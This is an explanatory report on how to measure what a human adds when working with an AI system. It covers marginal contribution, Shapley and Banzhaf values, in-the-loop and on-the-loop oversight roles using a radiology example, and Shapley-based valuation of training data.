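# Measuring the marginal human contribution in joint human-AI work

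## What is being measured, and the terms needed

When a person and an AI system produce a decision or a piece of work together, the marginal human contribution is the difference in quality between their joint result and the result the AI would have produced without the person. Researchers try to measure it using cooperative game theory (the branch of mathematics that studies how groups create value and how to divide it), measures of influence and of information, and experiments that compare people, AI systems and the two together. The question matters because hospitals, courts and employers put people beside AI systems on the assumption that the people improve, or at least safeguard, the results.

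Suppose a hospital uses an AI to draft its chest X-ray reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes one such tool, Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. For each X-ray, a radiologist looks at the image, reads the AI's draft, edits it or leaves it alone, and signs the report. No report leaves the department unsigned. After a month there are 1,000 signed reports, and the hospital's managers ask how much the radiologist contributed to them.

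### What "contributed" can mean

The managers may want to know whether the signed reports are more accurate than the AI's unedited drafts. This difference in accuracy is the effect on quality, and measuring it requires knowing each patient's actual condition, for example from a biopsy or a later scan.

Or they may care about influence, meaning how far the radiologist's choices determined what the reports said. In the simplest case, this can be measured by comparing the drafts with the signed reports, without knowing the patients' true conditions. A radiologist who rewrites a third of the drafts has a lot of influence even if the rewriting introduces as many errors as it removes.

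Human contribution can also mean the knowledge a person has, whether or not they use it. A radiologist may know from the patient's history that a shadow on the lung is an old scar, while the AI has only the image, but a tired radiologist may sign the report without using that knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes this approach, and measures how much one party's output could add to the decisions the other already makes. For written work, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) estimates what share of a text's information content came from the person. In its example of an AI-generated abstract, the person may have supplied only a subject, or almost the whole text for the AI to repeat. The finished abstract can be the same in both cases, although the human share is very small in the first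 and nearly total in the second.

Lastly, the managers may mean responsibility. The radiologist's name is on the report, and she answers for it if it is wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write that when an AI gives advice, the human usually keeps accountability for the final decision. But an institution can assign responsibility without regard to what the person did. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, warn of overseers who bear responsibility for outcomes they could not effectively influence. In mathematics, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a scale for how thoroughly someone has checked an AI-assisted proof, and on that scale accepting responsibility for the paper does not count as checking the proof.

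These meanings can give very different answers for the same month of work. Tian and Narayanan point out that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable interpretation until someone specifies the quantity being measured. Counting hours can give one figure, counting words or steps of a proof another, and judging the originality or importance of each part may give others. The statement "the radiologist contributed 40%" is likewise unclear unless it specifies what was measured.

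### Four quantities

Effect on quality is the easiest of these meanings to write down exactly. Let H stand for the human and A for the AI. A value function, v(S), gives the performance reached when only the members of group S take part. With two participants there are four possible groups, counting the empty one. Suppose that half of the 1,000 scans show disease, and that performance is the share of scans read correctly:

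| Quantity | Who takes part | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | Nobody reads the scans; the hospital reports every one as normal | 0.50 |
| v(H) | The radiologist, without the AI | 0.76 |
| v(A) | The AI, with its drafts sent out unsigned | 0.80 |
| v(HA) | The AI drafts, and the radiologist edits and signs | 0.80 |

The figures are invented, but they are close to some that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports for radiologists reading knee scans.

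The marginal human contribution is v(HA) − v(A), the change in the result from adding the person to the AI. Here it is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. Human augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, v(HA) > v(H), which is true here by 0.04. Human-AI synergy means that the person with AI does better than either does alone, v(HA) > max(v(H), v(A)). There is no synergy here, because v(A) is also 0.80.

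So the AI improves the radiologist's accuracy, but she doesn't improve the AI's. A hospital that compared only her work with and without the tool would see accuracy rise from 0.76 to 0.80 and might call the partnership a success. That comparison would correctly show that the tool helps her, but finding out whether she helps the tool requires v(A). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, complain that the few studies of generative AI that measure performance tend to omit v(A).

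A marginal contribution of zero doesn't mean the radiologist is incompetent. She adds 0.26 when compared with having neither her nor the AI, but nothing to the accuracy the AI already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an AI is valuable to a novice but has almost no value for an expert who already has the same information. The Shapley value would count both the 0.26 and the 0, because it averages a participant's marginal contribution over every order in which the participants could join.

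The literature has several names for these ideas. Vaccaro and colleagues use "AI augmentation" for a positive marginal human contribution, meaning that the combination beats the AI alone. For synergy, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used "complementary team performance", and Ferrario and colleagues later used "complementarity". Synergy is relative under all of these names. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone.

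The results depend heavily on the choice of v, and accuracy can be a poor choice, as breast screening shows. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for reading mammograms, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. A programme that reported every mammogram as normal without reading it would be right about 97% of the time but find no cancers. If v is accuracy, v(∅) is then about 0.97, and a person or an AI can add at most about 0.03. A sensible v for screening would penalise missed cancers heavily. It could also change whether including a person appears worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even when an AI is more accurate on average, people may still be worth including if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. An average can also hide differences in error rates between groups of patients. All four quantities can be calculated only when the right answers are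 known, so the radiologist can't use them to decide whether to trust the draft in front of her.

### Where a marginal contribution comes from

For a yes-or-no reading, it is possible to see which cases produce the number. Campagner and colleagues sort cases by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Now take the cases that the pair got right and subtract those that the AI got right. Every case in which the final decision agrees with the AI cancels out. Only the overrides remain, the cases in which the person's final decision differs from the AI's recommendation:

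v(HA) − v(A) = (correct overrides − incorrect overrides) ÷ all cases

A radiologist who signs every draft unchanged has a marginal contribution of zero by this formula. So does one who overrides 100 of the 1,000 drafts, correcting 50 wrong reports and introducing errors into 50 correct ones, because accuracy stays at 0.80. But the second radiologist changed what 100 patients were told, so distinguishing the two also requires a measure of influence.

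The formula also shows that when the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy requires only a positive marginal human contribution, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs that always keep a judgement on which the person and the AI agree. If the AI is more accurate, such a pair achieves synergy exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. Even rare overrides can be enough. For example, ten overrides in 1,000 cases, eight of them correct, give a positive contribution of 0.006.

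Both the formula and the table assume that each party can do the job alone, which is not true of some pairs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay and could not form the same judgement without it. One could still measure the surgeon without the overlay, but that would be measuring a rather different activity, and it is not obvious that the result should count as v(H).

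### In the loop and on the loop

The radiologist's position in the workflow is separate from her effect on it. People usually say someone is "in the loop" if she must act before anything happens, and "on the loop" if she watches a system that acts by default and she can stop or correct it.

Baum and Laux argue that the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is causal, and that the spatial picture of a loop obscures this. They call the role of a person in the loop constitutive, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. The role of a person on the loop is corrective. By default the process yields a decision without the person, but the person can step in and prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens,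 puts a computer that acts if the human approves one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux consider these two arrangements different in kind, because if the human does not respond, the action is blocked in the first but goes ahead in the second.

A radiologist who must sign off is a gate. Baum and Laux state explicitly that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine it has become. By contrast, Vara announced a European certification in September 2026 under which its AI can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist reading it, so for those scans v(A) describes a real arrangement. Monitoring software tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns a site to full radiologist reading when these go outside set limits.

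A person in a corrective role can change the decision at hand if they watch in real time, but if they review logs every week, they can change only later decisions. Baum and Laux call the second arrangement asynchronous. They add an anticipatory role for people who set limits on the system's behaviour in advance and revise those limits as they see how it performs. The same person can hold several of these roles at once. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change, which is a constitutive role, and may override the car's choice of route, which is a corrective one.

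Neither position determines how much the person contributes. The radiologist who signs everything is necessary to all 1,000 reports but improves none of them. A colleague on the loop who stops three bad reports in a month, and no good ones, is necessary to three outcomes and contributes 0.003. These figures depend on how v(A) is defined. If nothing can go out unsigned, removing the radiologist leaves no reports, so v(A) is zero and she appears to contribute the whole value of the service. In the table, v(A) is instead the value of the drafts if they go out unsigned. An assumption about what happens in place of a removed participant is called a baseline, and a different baseline can give a very different answer.

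Watching without intervening is harder to score. Baum and Laux accept that a person on the loop who looks at a sound output and lets it pass makes no causal difference to that output. They still think the watching matters, because the person would have stopped a defective output. But a month without AI errors leaves the same record whether the person was alert or asleep, so only cases in which the AI goes wrong can show the difference.

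### Why the answer matters for oversight

Organisations often point to a person in the process as evidence that someone has the AI under control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a deliberate control and safety layer that ideally prevents bad outcomes. An approval gate need not provide this protection. For Baum and Laux, oversight proper is a corrective role in which the person must also be prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks like human supervision but in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity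 to judge independently.

This report uses "nominal oversight" for cases where an organisation assigns a person to check an AI, but the outcomes are no better than they would have been without the check. This includes reviewers who never intervene when it would help, and those who intervene often but whose corrections do as much harm as good. Even a conscientious reviewer can provide only nominal oversight if they have too little time or information.

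A person can therefore easily satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without making a difference. The radiologist who signed all 1,000 drafts complied with a sign-off rule each time, including on the 200 scans the AI got wrong, and all 200 errors went out under her name. Some laws require the involvement to be meaningful, but then someone has to specify how an outsider would recognise meaningful involvement.

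## The Shapley value for one person and one AI system

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in his 1953 paper "A value for n-person games" as a way to decide how much of a joint result each player should get. Calculating it requires the performance of every group the players could form, including each player alone and the group with no players. For one person and one AI system, these are v(∅) for neither, v(H) for the person alone, v(A) for the AI system alone, and v(HA) for both together.

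### Averaging over orders

Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each player gets credit for the change in v at the moment they enter, and their Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For n players there are n! orders, but many of them give a player the same credit, since only the set of players already in the room matters and not the sequence in which they arrived. Collecting the orders by that set, S, gives the usual formula for player i:

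φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of members in S. *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, explains that the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* gives an example of three adventurers, Ren, Azel and Quinn, who have won 1,000 gold coins by beating a dragon. None of them could have won anything alone. Ren and Azel would have won 900 without Quinn, Ren and Quinn 400 without Azel, and Azel and Quinn 600 without Ren. The three can join the group in six possible orders. Quinn adds nothing in the two orders where he comes first, 400 when he joins only Ren, 600 when he joins only Azel, and 100 in each of the two orders where he comes last. His share is the average over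 the six orders, 200 coins. The same calculation gives Ren 350 and Azel 450, and the three shares add up to 1,000.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, likewise treats it as an evaluation made in advance, comparable to the utility of a lottery. On this reading, the Shapley value is what a player is worth before anyone knows which other players will take part. For a radiologist who works beside an AI every day, the AI's participation is already known.

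### Why four axioms leave only one answer

People who use the Shapley value usually justify it as the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. They rarely defend its use of random orders directly.

The efficiency axiom says that the players' values add up to everything the full group produces. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, write this total as the full group's performance minus v(∅). Many texts set v(∅) to zero. This is harmless because, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) point out in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, adding the same constant to every v changes nobody's value. Symmetry requires equal values for two players who would add the same amount to any group. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group, including the empty one. Additivity says that if a value function is the sum of two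 others, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list had three axioms because one condition covered both efficiency and the null player.

With two players it is easy to see why these conditions leave no choice. Any set of four performance figures splits into three simpler games on top of v(∅). In one, the person produces v(H) − v(∅), whether or not the AI is there. In another, the AI produces v(A) − v(∅), whether or not the person is there. The third produces something only when both take part, and the amount is whatever remains:

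I = v(HA) − v(H) − v(A) + v(∅)

This is the interaction term. In the person's game the AI is a null player and gets zero, so by efficiency the person gets everything, and the reverse holds in the AI's game. In the joint game the two are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them half of I. Additivity then says to add up the three results:

φ_H = v(H) − v(∅) + ½I = ½[v(H) − v(∅)] + ½[v(HA) − v(A)]

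Averaging over the random orders also gives the right-hand side. Half the time the person joins first and adds v(H) − v(∅), and half the time the person joins after the AI and adds v(HA) − v(A). With more participants, the proof is the same except that it needs one simple game for every possible group of them. Game theorists call these unanimity games because each one produces value only when all members of its group are present. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* gives this definition.

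Additivity is the axiom people find least natural, and the Shapley value can be derived without it. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) replaces additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's value is at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. Young observes that the proof needs only a consequence of strong monotonicity, which is that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. A person working with an AI has two marginal contributions, v(H) − v(∅) and v(HA) − v(A). Anyone who accepts efficiency, symmetry and Young's condition must therefore give them equal weight.

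The Banzhaf value, a similar measure from the study of voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions over all the groups that player could join, rather than over the orders in which players could join. Each group has the same weight, 1 ÷ 2^(n−1), where n is the number of players. A person paired with one AI can join only two groups, the empty one and the AI, and both methods give each a weight of one half, so the two values are identical. They can differ once there is a third player. The adventurers' Banzhaf values are 425 for Ren, 525 for Azel and 275 for Quinn, which add up to 1,225 coins when there are only 1,000 to share. A hospital with one reader and one model would have to choose between the methods only if it added a second reader or a second model.

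### A person at 70% and an AI at 90%

Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, the person alone 70%, and the AI alone 90%. The table shows two possible results for the pair, in percentage points except where marked.

| | Pair scores 90% | Pair scores 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal human contribution, v(HA) − v(A) | 0 | −4 |
| Person's Shapley value, φ_H | 10 | 8 |
| AI's Shapley value, φ_A | 30 | 28 |
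| Total shared out, v(HA) − v(∅) | 40 | 36 |
| Interaction term, I | −20 | −24 |

In the first column, the person makes no difference to the AI's accuracy but still receives 10 points, half of the 20 points by which she beats guessing. In the second column, she makes the results worse but still receives 8 points. Her Shapley value would turn negative only if the pair's accuracy fell below 70%, 20 points below the AI's accuracy alone. A positive φ_H therefore does not show that the person helps.

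The first column could describe someone who approves everything the AI produces. She adds 20 points to the empty group, so she isn't a null player, which the axiom defines as someone who adds nothing to any group. An approver is a null player only if she would do no better than guessing on her own. The formula credits a skilled approver for what she could do alone, even if she never does it.

The Shapley value can rank two workers in the opposite order from their marginal contributions. A novice who is no better than chance unaided, but has learned to spot one kind of mistake that the AI makes, might raise the pair's accuracy from 90% to 94%. Her marginal contribution is then 4 points and her Shapley value is 2. The skilled approver, whose marginal contribution is zero, has a Shapley value of 10. If the approver takes a course that raises her unaided accuracy to 80% but still approves everything,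 her Shapley value rises to 15. This is consistent with Young's monotonicity, because one of her two marginal contributions has grown and the other has stayed the same.

The gap between the two measures is always half the interaction term:

φ_H = [v(HA) − v(A)] − ½I

When I is zero, they agree, and both equal what the person adds alone. *Technical Note* (2020), on interactions between players, calls such a player, who adds the same amount to any group they join, a "dummy". The term can be confusing because Mase and colleagues use it for the null player, who adds nothing.

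A negative interaction term usually means only that the two parties can do many of the same cases, not that they work badly together. In this example, the term would be positive only if the pair scored above 70 + 90 − 50 = 110%, which is impossible. A pair that scored 95% would have achieved human-AI synergy even though its interaction term would be −15. A positive term does guarantee synergy, provided neither party alone does worse than guessing.

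### Whether the axioms fit

Efficiency makes most sense when the players have a good reason to form the full group. Game theorists often assume superadditivity, meaning that two separate groups never lose by merging, and Young's 1982 proof is for superadditive games. For a pair, superadditivity means an interaction term of at least zero, which the cap on accuracy has just ruled out. The 86% pair fails an even weaker condition, monotonicity of the value function, under which adding a player never lowers the total. (This is a condition on v, not Young's monotonicity axiom.) In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) regard this condition as essential in the study of credit for intellectual work.

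The Shapley value can still be calculated when adding someone lowers the total. *Cooperative Games* includes a variant in which Ren and Azel would win 1,100 coins by themselves but only 1,000 with Quinn. Averaging over the orders still gives Quinn about 133 coins, even though his joining reduced the group's winnings by 100. Similarly, the person in the 86% pair gets 8 of the 36 points, or 22%, although the AI would have earned 40 points without her. Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to what the pair achieved, but it doesn't establish whether the two should work together.

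Shapley's definition of v avoids the problem. In his 1967 paper, v(S) is the amount a group can be sure of winning, whatever the other players do. A pair that includes a 90% AI can be sure of 90% by always following the AI, so v(HA) could never be 86% and the marginal human contribution could never be negative. This definition suits bargaining, which depends on what the players could achieve. But someone evaluating a human check needs to know what the pair actually does, including when the person overrules a correct AI. Shapley did not design the formula for a v that records actual behaviour.

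Symmetry also raises the question of whether an AI system counts as a player. In one of Shapley's examples, the players are peasants who supply the labour and a landlord who does no work but owns the cornfield. The field itself is not a player. If there is only one peasant, the peasant and the landlord split the value of the crop equally. By analogy, an AI's 30 points would belong to whoever owns or supplies it, and a hospital that has bought the system outright might reasonably claim both shares as its own to distribute.

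Another option is to treat the AI as part of the conditions of work. Goala, Goswami and Borkotokey (2025), in *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information*, model a firm with two employees whose pay depends on their Shapley shares of the output. Only the employees are players, and the machine is the rule that turns effort and skill into output. They assume that the machine produces nothing by itself, so the employees' shares add up to the whole output. Without that assumption, an AI treated as a condition of work still performs at 90% when the person leaves. The person is then the only player in a game that starts from v(A), and her Shapley value is v(HA) − v(A). Her share therefore depends largely on whether the AI is treated as a tool or a partner, which is decided before anything is measured.

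The Shapley value also depends on how many players the AI counts as. Suppose the AI consists of a model and a separate image-processing program, each useless without the other. Counting them as two players instead of one raises the chance that a person joining in random order arrives before there is a working AI from one half to two-thirds. In the 86% example, this raises her Shapley value from 8 to 12, while her marginal contribution to the complete AI stays at −4. In a similar case from the essay *Shapley values* (2019), which favours the method for assessing charities, a small organisation that sends out vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the Indian government counts as one player, but about 45,000 when the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

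Additivity is less of a problem here than its reputation suggests. Hart explains that it can be read to mean that if the players are equally likely to face either of two games, their value is the average of their values in the two. Accuracy over many cases is already an average, so additivity lets an evaluator split the cases by type. Suppose nine-tenths of the cases are routine, where the AI is right 95% of the time, and one-tenth are rare, where it is right only 45% of the time. The person alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds. When she works with the AI, accuracy stays at 95% on the routine cases and rises to 60% on the rare ones.

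Her Shapley value is 10 points on routine cases and 17.5 on rare ones, for a weighted average of 10.75. Her marginal contribution is 0 on routine cases and 15 on rare ones, for a weighted average of 1.5. Both measures are additive, but the marginal contribution shows much more clearly that she matters only on the rare cases. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider additivity harder to defend than efficiency or the null player axiom, because two results may depend on each other. For instance, the hospital might give credit only if a patient's scan and blood test were both read correctly.

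### Fixing the order of work

In many workplaces the AI first produces a draft or a recommendation and the person then reviews it, so the order isn't random. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) extends Shapley's method to situations where some players may enter only after certain others, and it averages only over the orders that respect this rule. This version keeps efficiency, linearity (which includes additivity) and the null player axiom. It replaces symmetry with hierarchical strength, a condition that determines how players share the proceeds of a unanimity game (van den Brink and Dietz, *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*).

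Frye and colleagues adapted a more general version for explaining the predictions of AI models. Their asymmetric Shapley values allow any set of probabilities over the orders, and reduce to the ordinary Shapley value when all orders are equally likely. For two players, a single number is enough. Let p be the probability that the person joins first:

φ_H(p) = p[v(H) − v(∅)] + (1 − p)[v(HA) − v(A)]

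If the AI always acts first, p is zero and the person's value reduces to v(HA) − v(A), the marginal human contribution. For the pair that scores 86%, the choice of p has these effects:

| Probability that the person joins first | Person's value | AI's value | What the person's value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | Her skill without the AI |
| ½ (the Shapley value) | 8 | 28 | An equal mix of the two |
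| 0 | −4 | 40 | The effect of adding her to the AI |

Every row adds up to 36, so efficiency holds. The rows differ in how they divide the interaction term of −24. With equal probabilities, each party's share is 12 points less than what it could do alone. When the AI comes first, its share is the full 40, and the entire interaction term is subtracted from the person's share. This also removes the oddity about efficiency, because the shares of 40 and −4 show that the AI would do better without her.

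Frye and colleagues argue against symmetry with a case that closely resembles an approver's. If one input to a model completely determines another, both carry the same information, and symmetry splits the credit between them. They suggest that one might prefer to give all the credit to the input that comes first causally. A hospital that never tested its radiologist without the AI might use the accuracy of her signed reports as v(H). If she approves everything, that figure is 90%, the same as v(A) and v(HA), and the ordinary Shapley value gives her 20 of the 40 points for copying the AI. If the AI goes first, she gets zero even with this faulty measurement, because the formula no longer includes v(H).

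Changing the order can also change which player looks most important. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but with the same model and data, it received the largest value of any feature when they put age, sex, native country and race ahead of later circumstances such as education and marital status. Software packages for R and Python, such as the one described in *shapr* (2025), now compute these asymmetric values once the user supplies the causal order, so most of the effort goes into justifying that order.

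The sequence of events doesn't completely determine the order in which the person and the AI should join. Frye and colleagues describe one approach that places root causes first and another that places immediate causes first. For an AI draft reviewed by a person, the second approach would have the person join before the AI and would give her 20 points for unaided work she never did. The first approach is the natural one for evaluating a reviewer.

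The order in which players join the calculation is also separate from the order in which they work. In the formula, v(HA) is the same whether the person joins first or second. But a radiologist who forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's draft may reach different conclusions from one who starts with the draft. If the hospital switches to having radiologists form their opinions first, it must measure the new v(HA), because setting p to 1 won't account for the change.

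### Sharing credit and testing a check

The case for averaging over orders is strongest when people are dividing credit or pay. *Shapley values* uses the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz each invented it independently, so removing either one would have changed nothing, and both have a marginal contribution of zero. Yet it seems wrong to give nobody credit for calculus, and the Shapley value gives each man half. Hart points out more generally that marginal contributions to the full group do not usually add up to the total, which makes them unsuitable for dividing a fixed sum.

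A random order also protects against opportunism. In the same essay, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give to a project that needs $2,000. If the last person to join took credit for the whole project, Alice would benefit from waiting until Bob had paid. When a person works with an AI, the temptation to exploit the order would fall to whoever designs the workflow. An employer who paid people for whatever they added when they joined could pay them less by having the AI go first, even if the finished work was the same. In the pair that scores 90%, the person would be paid for 20 points if she went first and for none if she went second.

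The symmetric version suits the setting of *Crowd IQ* well. In that paper, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) took answers that British teenagers had given to a standard intelligence test of 60 visual puzzles. They merged a group's answers into one answer sheet, by majority vote or with a statistical model, and scored it as though one person had filled it in. A teenager's "contextual IQ" is their Shapley value in this game, which depends on their own ability and on whether they know things the rest of the group doesn't. Nobody saw anyone else's answers, so the researchers could score any group from the existing sheets, and there was no sequence of work for the calculation to ignore. When a person reviews an AI's output, the work does have a sequence, and the existing records don't show how the person would have done alone.

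The symmetric value also has a practical meaning when the AI is sometimes unavailable. *Compositional RL* interprets a model's Shapley value as its expected usefulness across all the teams it might join. A radiologist can work with the AI or without it, so φ_H is what she would be worth if the AI were out of service half the time. That would be strange in a modern hospital, but p can be set to a realistic value. If the AI is out of service 1% of the time, the person in the 86% example is worth 0.01 × 20 − 0.99 × 4, or about −3.8 points. Her value is positive only if the AI is out of service more than a sixth of the time. A hospital that wants to keep skilled people as a reserve has a legitimate reason to pay for v(H), but it could do so openly without crediting them for the AI's daily accuracy.

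Crediting people by Shapley value can give them an incentive to choose less valuable work. *Shapley values* gives an informal proof that people who each maximise their own Shapley value per dollar will also maximise the total, but Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this can fail when someone can choose between ways of producing a result. In their construction, a creator can take a route that depends entirely on her own work and is worth very little, or one that is worth far more but to which she contributes nothing. The null player axiom gives her zero credit for the better route, so she earns more credit from the worse one. They show that every rule satisfying efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom has this defect, including the versions that fix the order. A writer who could submit an AI's excellent draft or replace it with her own weaker one would face the same choice.

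Dividing credit is also separate from deciding who is responsible for mistakes, so a Shapley share of 22% doesn't make someone responsible for 22% of the harm. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who contributed what can be evidence about accountability but cannot settle it.

When the hospital tests whether human review helps, it doesn't need to divide a total between the reviewer and the AI. It will run the AI in any case, and wants to know what would happen to the results if nobody reviewed them. Putting the AI first, which credits the reviewer with v(HA) − v(A), answers this directly if the drafts could go out without review. If the rules forbid that, v(A) needs a different baseline and the answer changes. This difference leaves out the reviewer's unaided skill, which is a reasonable objection when setting her salary, but in a test of the check that skill counts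 only if it affects the final decisions.

The symmetric Shapley value is particularly misleading as AI systems improve. Someone who is right 70% of the time unaided and approves everything the AI produces has a Shapley value of 10 points whether the AI is right 75% or 99% of the time.

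## Shapley values for training data and for model inputs

Much of the practical experience with the Shapley value in AI comes from data valuation and feature attribution, neither of which involves a person checking a decision. In data valuation, the players are the examples a model learned from. In feature attribution, they are the pieces of information behind a single prediction, such as a loan applicant's income and age. A computer can rerun a model with any of these players left out, so researchers have tried the method on far more groups than anyone could arrange with radiologists.

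### Training examples as players

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines v(S) as the score that a model trained only on the examples in group S gets on separate test cases. Suppose a hospital uses medical histories supplied by 1,000 patients to train a model that predicts heart disease. The value v of any 300 patients is the accuracy of a model trained on those 300 histories alone. A patient's Shapley value is the average improvement in accuracy when her record is added to those already included, taken over all the orders in which the records could be added. Researchers estimate this average from a random sample of orders. A record's Shapley value can change with the learning algorithm, the test and the other patients' records.

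The obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which means training one model on all the data and another without one example, then taking the difference between their scores. For a person working with an AI, the same calculation gives the marginal human contribution, v(HA) − v(A).

Leave-one-out gives odd results when the data contain duplicates. Suppose examples 1 and 2 are identical, and a model trained on nothing scores 0:

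v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 10

Removing either example changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding them. It gives each example 5, because whichever is added first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Newton and Leibniz similarly share the credit for calculus. The leave-one-out value of 0 is right for someone deciding whether to delete one of the two examples, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to delete both.

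Sharing credit among duplicates lets people profit by making copies. If the owner of example 1 submits it twice, there are three identical examples with a Shapley value of 3.33 each, and the owner's total rises from 5 to 6.67. The Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight, is 2.5 for each of the three. The copier's total stays at 5, but the other owner's drops from 5 to 2.5.

Ghorbani and Zou justify their choice with the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms. They state that only the Shapley value, or a constant multiple of it, satisfies these axioms, and that leave-one-out does not. This is wrong, because leave-one-out satisfies all three. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) class both leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value as "semivalues", which satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency. So the case for the Shapley value over leave-one-out rests on efficiency, the requirement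 that the values add up to the full group's result. In the duplicate example, the leave-one-out values add up to 0, while the full group's result is 10.

### What the removal experiments found

Ghorbani and Zou tested their Shapley values on records from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained one model on 1,000 patients to predict breast cancer and another on 1,000 to predict skin cancer. They removed patients one at a time, retraining after each removal. Accuracy fell when they removed the patients with the highest values first, and rose when they started with the lowest. Adding new patients who resembled the high-value ones helped more than choosing new patients at random or by leave-one-out scores.

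The method was also good at finding labelling errors. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some examples in three data sets, including 600 of the 3,000 messages in a spam filter's training set. When they inspected examples from the lowest Shapley value upwards, they found the wrong labels early in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one type of model, but with the other two it was about as good as inspecting examples in random order.

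Shapley values do not always expose a harmful human reviewer the way they expose a mislabelled example, which gets a low value because it does harm in nearly every group it joins. The reviewer in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time alone and lowers the AI's accuracy from 90% to 86%, still has a Shapley value of 8 points.

The value of a training example also depends on the test set used to calculate it. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using photographs of which only 21% showed women. They calculated each photograph's value on a test set designed to represent both sexes and different skin colours equally. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable 20% showed women. Removing the photographs with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy on the balanced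 test set from 84.1% to 91.5%. With a test set mostly of men, the same photographs would probably have had quite different values.

Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly what their data are worth by this measure, and their results show why that could be awkward. When they valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, so under a strict payment rule it would have had to pay to take part. They suspect the value was negative because age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole data set, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly.

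### Noise and Data Banzhaf

Most early tests used models that come out the same whenever they are trained on the same data. Neural networks usually don't, because their training involves random choices, so the same data give a slightly different score on each run. Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in these random choices. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

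The instability comes partly from how the Shapley value weights groups. With ten examples, an example's contribution to the empty group has a weight of 1/10, while its contribution to any particular group of four has a weight of 1/1,260. An error in one heavily weighted score can therefore change the ranking. Leave-one-out is worse because it puts all its weight on a single group. The Banzhaf value gives each group the same weight, 1/512. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.856.

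Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue by a measure they call the safety margin. This is the smallest total error in the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. For ten examples, their formulas give a margin of 1 times the difference between the two examples for leave-one-out, 5.8 times for the Shapley value and 16 times for the Banzhaf value.

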